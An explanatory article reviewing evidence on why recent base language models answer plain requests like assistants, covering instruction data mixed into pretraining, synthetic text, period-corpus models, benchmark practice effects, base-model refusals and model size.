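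Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using a modern judge introduces modern taste. After preference training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. They describe the finished model as independent of modern chat transcripts and instruction data, but that description fits the training on old manuals much better than the training on conversations with Claude. Claude also judged talkie both during training and in the evaluation, so the higher score may partly reflect Claude's particular preferences.

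Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept tighter control over the responses. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In its instruction data, every word of a response had to come from a particular passage of old text or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". If V(p) is the set of words in the passage p and A is the short list, each word had to belong to

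V(p) ∪ A.

Numbers also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded responses that broke the rule but allowed for different word endings and errors in the scanned text.

Luo and colleagues built two training sets this way. The small one follows LIMA, with 1,000 single exchanges and 30 conversations. Half the conversations come from catechisms and literary dialogues by writers including Lucian and Dickens, and half from debates in the British Parliament. Claude Opus wrote the requests for the single exchanges, and people checked them for modern knowledge. For the large set, Luo and colleagues trained their own base model to write a request that would fit a given response. A modern model then filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. Modern models therefore influenced the requests and the selection, but not the wording of the answers.

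The two versions were then compared with GPT-1900, a model half the size that had learned to follow instructions from responses written freely by modern models. On 376 AlpacaEval requests that a person in 1913 could have understood, the version with the small training set won 46.5% of comparisons and the version with the large one won 42.0%. On IFEval's more exact instructions, neither differed significantly from GPT-1900. The large set helped more on IFEval, where the version trained on it was close to talkie on three of four measures, while the other was significantly worse on all four. As in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, a small set helped a lot with open-ended requests but was not enough for tasks where a program could check the result.

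Luo and colleagues also asked the models about historical events before their cutoff dates. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. An answer counted as fully correct if it had the right year and an accurate detail not in the question, and as partly correct if it had only the detail.

| Model | Fully correct (%) | At least partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
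| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TypewriterLM, small training set | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| TypewriterLM, large training set | 6.2 | 20.3 |

Talkie may have learned some of these events from its encyclopedia entries and its conversations with Claude. These are unlikely to account for a twelvefold rise, so its base model had probably already learned many of the events but didn't produce them when asked. TypewriterLM is a cleaner comparison because it was further trained on only 1,030 examples, all with answers from old texts. After that training, it gave a correct detail more than three times as often.

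## Why many recent base models answer questions anyway

A base model has had no post-training, but its pretraining data may still include many answers written by or for AI assistants. People have posted chatbot output on the web since late 2022, and developers collect it with other web text. Developers also deliberately add questions with answers and instructions with responses. Either source could help explain why Qwen2.5's base models attempted every mathematics problem in Liu and colleagues' test, while the older and far larger GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it.

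### Chatbot text on the web

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so older web pages contain hardly any text from chatbots of its kind. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted stock chatbot phrases in training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a 2020 corpus of 383 billion tokens. In Dolma v1.7, a newer corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 730 times in all. It occurs about 1,700 times in the instruction-tuning data for OLMo 2, an open model, although Dolma is roughly 4,000 times as large as that data.

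These counts miss most chatbot text, because an answer about bread dough, for example, usually doesn't mention language models. They still suggest that chatbot answers were a tiny part of that web corpus, and that a developer who wants to train a base model on many of them has to add them to the training data.

### Answers that developers add

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that Qwen's developers mixed high-quality instruction data for many tasks into pretraining, as they had for previous Qwen models, to improve instruction following and learning from examples in the prompt. They also used existing Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. This makes it more plausible that the training of Qwen2.5, the next generation, included questions joined to their answers, as Liu and colleagues suspected.

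The chipmaker NVIDIA gives much more detail in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The corpus includes a category of synthetic text in the style of instruction-tuning data, with separate parts for code, science and general requests. The reports on two smaller models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), list the same category.

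NVIDIA also generated large sets of questions and answers for the Ultra model. For one set, it used the training examples of many public benchmarks to produce new multiple-choice and free-form questions of the same kinds. For another, a program extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles, and a post-trained Qwen3 model turned each statement into a question. The base model therefore learned partly from text that an assistant had written.

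NVIDIA tested the effect of the benchmark-style questions by including them in 100 billion tokens of further training for an existing base model. The model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%, and its mathematics scores hardly changed. These benchmarks measure correct answers, not whether the model also became more likely to attempt a plain request.

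Many developers save such data for mid-training. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that companies use the term inconsistently. For one Microsoft model, it meant adding documents that were long or in other languages, while the OLMo 2 team associated it with selected data and a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Tu and colleagues call the questions and instructions added at this stage a warm-up for later tasks. They cite studies in which instruction data made up only about 1% of training samples but significantly reduced the instruction tuning needed afterwards.

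An invented example shows how 1% could have such a large effect. Suppose that a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, that a bare question opens a document once in every million tokens, and that a helpful answer follows 25% of the time. The corpus then contains 10 million bare questions, 2.5 million of them with a helpful answer. Now add instruction data equal to 1% of the corpus, in examples of 500 tokens each. This adds 200 million questions, every one with an answer, and the share of bare questions that have one becomes

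(2.5 million + 200 million) ÷ (10 million + 200 million) ≈ 96%.

All the old web pages are still in the corpus, but few of them open with a bare question, and the new examples easily outnumber those that do. A model of any size that imitates this corpus well will therefore nearly always answer a bare question. But if the developers put chat markers around every added question, the model learns mainly what follows a question with markers, and it will still treat a bare question as the opening of a web page.

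### Two approaches to synthetic text

In the conference talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at the AI developer Arcee AI, describes a broader change in the data used to train base models. By Singh's count, web text, including Wikipedia, made up about 85% of GPT-3's training mix, and general knowledge made up about half of Llama 3's. Web text makes up 15% of the mix for Microsoft's recent model MAI-Thinking-1. Code and science make up much of the rest, because developers now choose pretraining data partly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

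The 15% matches the 14.9% in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), but the comparison with GPT-3 exaggerates the fall. Microsoft AI counts web pages about science and mathematics under those subjects, which make up another 21.2% of the mix. Counting all of both categories as web text would raise the web's share to about 36%. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, web text, including synthetic versions of web pages, made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The web's share has clearly fallen, but the size of the fall depends on what counts as web text.

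Singh also gives a technical reason for adding post-training data early. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. If post-training suddenly introduces very different text, some of these sub-networks can receive far too many tokens. A base model may therefore answer questions partly as a side effect of choices its developers made for other reasons.

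Unlike NVIDIA, Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pretraining, and it tried to remove AI-written text from the web pages it collected. The language models it used to clean up pages could delete text but not add any. For mid-training, it used a selection from the same corpus. Microsoft AI writes that pretraining and mid-training gave the model broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave", and that the model learned how to behave during reinforcement learning.

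That sentence describes the developer's intention and is not a measurement. Microsoft AI judged the base model mainly by its loss on texts kept out of training, such as worked solutions and forum discussions. That loss doesn't measure how often the model answers a plain request. The corpus must still contain many answers written by people. But the base model has about a trillion parameters and was trained on little assistant text, so its replies to plain requests would be unusually good evidence about the effect of size alone.

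### Trinity Large before and after the last stages of pretraining

In January 2026, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announced the release of two base models from a single training run. Both are mixture-of-experts models with about 400 billion parameters, of which they use 13 billion for each token. Trinity-Large-Base is the finished base model, trained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy saved at 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate fell and, according to the announcement, "without any instruct data". Arcee AI said that most available base models have some instruction data "baked in", and that researchers could use TrueBase to study what a model learns from ordinary pretraining data alone.

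TrueBase and the finished model have the same number of parameters, so size couldn't explain a difference in how often they answer questions. The published comparison covers only benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores from the models' documentation, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base*.

| Test | TrueBase, 10 trillion tokens (%) | Finished base model, 17 trillion tokens (%) |
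|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 48.2 | 65.2 |

The finished model gained only about 2 points in general knowledge but 17 in competition mathematics. Every test in the table put four to eight solved examples in the prompt, which showed both models that an answer should follow the question. TrueBase scored well with these examples, so it can answer questions, but the tests don't show whether it would do so without them.

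Comparing how they reply to plain requests would be more useful, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of instruction data. The finished model was trained on 7 trillion more tokens, with more code, mathematics and science and more strictly selected pages. Its learning rate also fell towards the end, and its training included longer documents. Any of these changes could affect how it responds.

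It is also unclear how much the two models differ in instruction data. The documentation for the finished model lists its instruction data as "None" too, which is hard to reconcile with the contrast in the announcement. Arcee AI may mean only that instruction tuning had not begun.

TrueBase was probably trained on plenty of questions with answers as well. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewriting web pages, and one method was to turn a page into questions and answers. Later phases used higher proportions of mathematics and code, but every phase drew on the same mixture. TrueBase may well be closer to a pure text predictor than most recent base models, but it learned to predict synthetic text as well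 as text written by people.

### How much of newer models' lead comes from practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied the effect of such data across many models. Training on the test task means choosing a model's training data based on how people will test it, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. It differs from cheating, in which the test's own questions leak into the training data.

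They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because reports on models from around then begin to mention instruction data in pretraining, or text reworked into questions and answers. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new,

where r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing. The last term applies only to the newer models, so θ is their average lead over older models with the same C. They estimated C as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

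The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the lead was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved far more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

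Nobody outside the companies can check most of the training corpora, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the pattern by training copies of older models on the same practice data. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as newer models had outscored older ones. Training both groups on the practice data removed this gap too.

Changing the test format gives stronger evidence about what the newer models had learned. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. It can also be scored by leaving the options out of the prompt and checking which answer's full wording the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared, even without extra practice. On ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored on full wording, newer models had no clear lead until the researchers rewrote the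 questions as multiple choice. The newer models then led by 11 to 12 points. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the practice problems came to about 200 million tokens, enough to teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the form of an answer. The older models may have caught up on GSM8K by learning new mathematics rather than by showing an ability they already had.

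After the adjustment, the best scores for a given amount of computation were still modestly higher with newer models. Developers had also started to train smaller models on more text, and smaller models are much cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after about the same amount of pretraining computation.

The study also found that size helps. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near guessing until pretraining had used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the amount for a model with 6.9 billion parameters in the Pythia family. Above that point, scores rose without any deliberate practice. Microsoft AI also notes that models typically become able to answer multiple-choice questions only at a surprisingly large scale of pretraining. But after 64,000 practice questions, the older models' scores began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations,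 less than a twentieth as much. With enough scale, a model can learn this format from the few examples in ordinary text, but it can learn it with far less computation from a small amount of suitable data.

The MMLU and GSM8K prompts were not plain requests either, because each contained five solved examples. The scores also counted correct answers, not attempts to answer. The practice data still made a large difference, and it would probably matter at least as much when a prompt has no examples to show what should come next.

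### Base models that refuse

Some base models also refuse harmful requests, which many people attribute entirely to post-training. In one test of three pairs of models, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. Refusal is a sign of assistant-like behaviour because it treats the request as addressed to the model, whereas continuing the text with more requests does not.

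The base models were Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. LLaMA 1's web training text predates ChatGPT's release, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so refusals in base models don't all come from chatbot text. People also often turn down harmful requests in ordinary writing.

The models' refusals differed more in wording than in number. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat assistant would, while LLaMA 1 tended to give a short, blunt statement. LLaMA 1's chat version gave long moral explanations. One would expect this pattern if the two newer models had been trained on assistants' refusals and LLaMA 1 had not. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the request instead of answering, and the models differed in many other ways. For instance, Gemma's developers had filtered unsafe text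 out of its training data.

The prompts also gave the models more information than a plain request would, by marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Qwen, the smallest model, handled its family's chat template without trouble, which is easier to explain by its training data than by its size. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its official template, but responded properly when the label for its turn was changed from "model" to "assistant". Because wording can affect responses this much, the 48% is only a rough estimate. The scoring method may also have missed some refusals, since it looked for common opening phrases such as "I cannot".

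### Four trillion tokens with little effect

If chatbot text on the web were enough to make a base model act as an assistant, a model trained on recent web text should gradually start to do so during pretraining. Šekrst expected to see this in OLMo 2, whose corpus included assistant transcripts, but did not. To find out where models' statements about their own consciousness come from, Šekrst gave the same 40 items to the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model at many points in its training, and again after each stage of post-training.

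One item was the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have". Over four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability of "feelings" as the next word never exceeded 2% after the first billion. The model gave "access" a much higher probability, probably because people often write that they don't have access to something. Instruction tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised the probability of "feelings" from 0.1% to 25%. The share of longer responses in which the model referred to itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

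The base model had still learned something about chatbots. It mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It rarely wrote as an AI in the first person, and 74% of those cases came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a question after "Q:" followed by a blank "A:", the model wrote as an AI in the first person 0.8% of the time. Šekrst concludes that the web text taught the model to depict a talking machine, and that instruction tuning made this character the default speaker.

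The phrase counts may explain this result. At 0.28 occurrences per billion tokens, the invented corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain "as an AI language model" about 2,800 times, compared with 10 million bare questions. Even if there were a hundred times as many chatbot answers, they would hardly affect what usually follows a question. OLMo 2's instruction data contained the phrase almost 10,000 times as often per token, always in text someone had chosen for the purpose. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that stray web transcripts turn a base model into an assistant, but not against a similar effect from the much larger amounts of question-and-answer text that developers add themselves.

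Šekrst's models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn more from rare transcripts. The phrase counts are also approximate for OLMo 2, because Dolma v1.7 is similar but not identical to its training corpus.

A more important limit is that a model can describe itself as an AI without being helpful, and can answer questions without describing itself as one. When Šekrst asked the fully pretrained base model about its inner life in the "Q:" and "A:" format, 30% of its continuations claimed to have the experience in question and 41% denied it. It therefore gave a recognisable answer about 71% of the time, though almost never as an AI. After all of post-training, the figure was 67%, so on this measure the model answered about as often as before, although the speaker and the content of the answers had changed. Because the format already called for an answer,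 the flat curve for self-description can't show whether the base model became more likely to answer plain questions during pretraining.

### Data and size

The most likely main reason that many recent base models respond like assistants is that developers deliberately add questions and answers to the training data. Developers have described adding such text to improve instruction following, and this explanation is consistent with the behavior appearing in very small models. The practice experiments also show that a modest amount of such text can reproduce the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation. Chatbot output on the web has probably influenced the style of the answers, as the refusals suggest, but the evidence that it makes models answer by default is weak.

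Size has a partly separate effect. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice, scores still rose steadily with pretraining computation, which explained nearly all the variation between models. Computation depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so the result doesn't isolate size, but it supports the common view that larger models trained on more text give better answers. Larger models can probably also learn the habit of answering from fewer examples, as the older models did with multiple-choice questions. This would make size and suitable data partial substitutes.

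It is still unclear how large base models behave when they have seen little or no assistant text. The models trained on the least of it, like talkie, whose corpus ends in 1930, are small by current standards. To separate the effect of size from the effect of assistant text, a developer would need to train base models of several sizes, both with and without instruction data. If the larger models trained without it answered plain requests more often than the smaller ones, that would be the first direct evidence that size alone makes a base model helpful by default.
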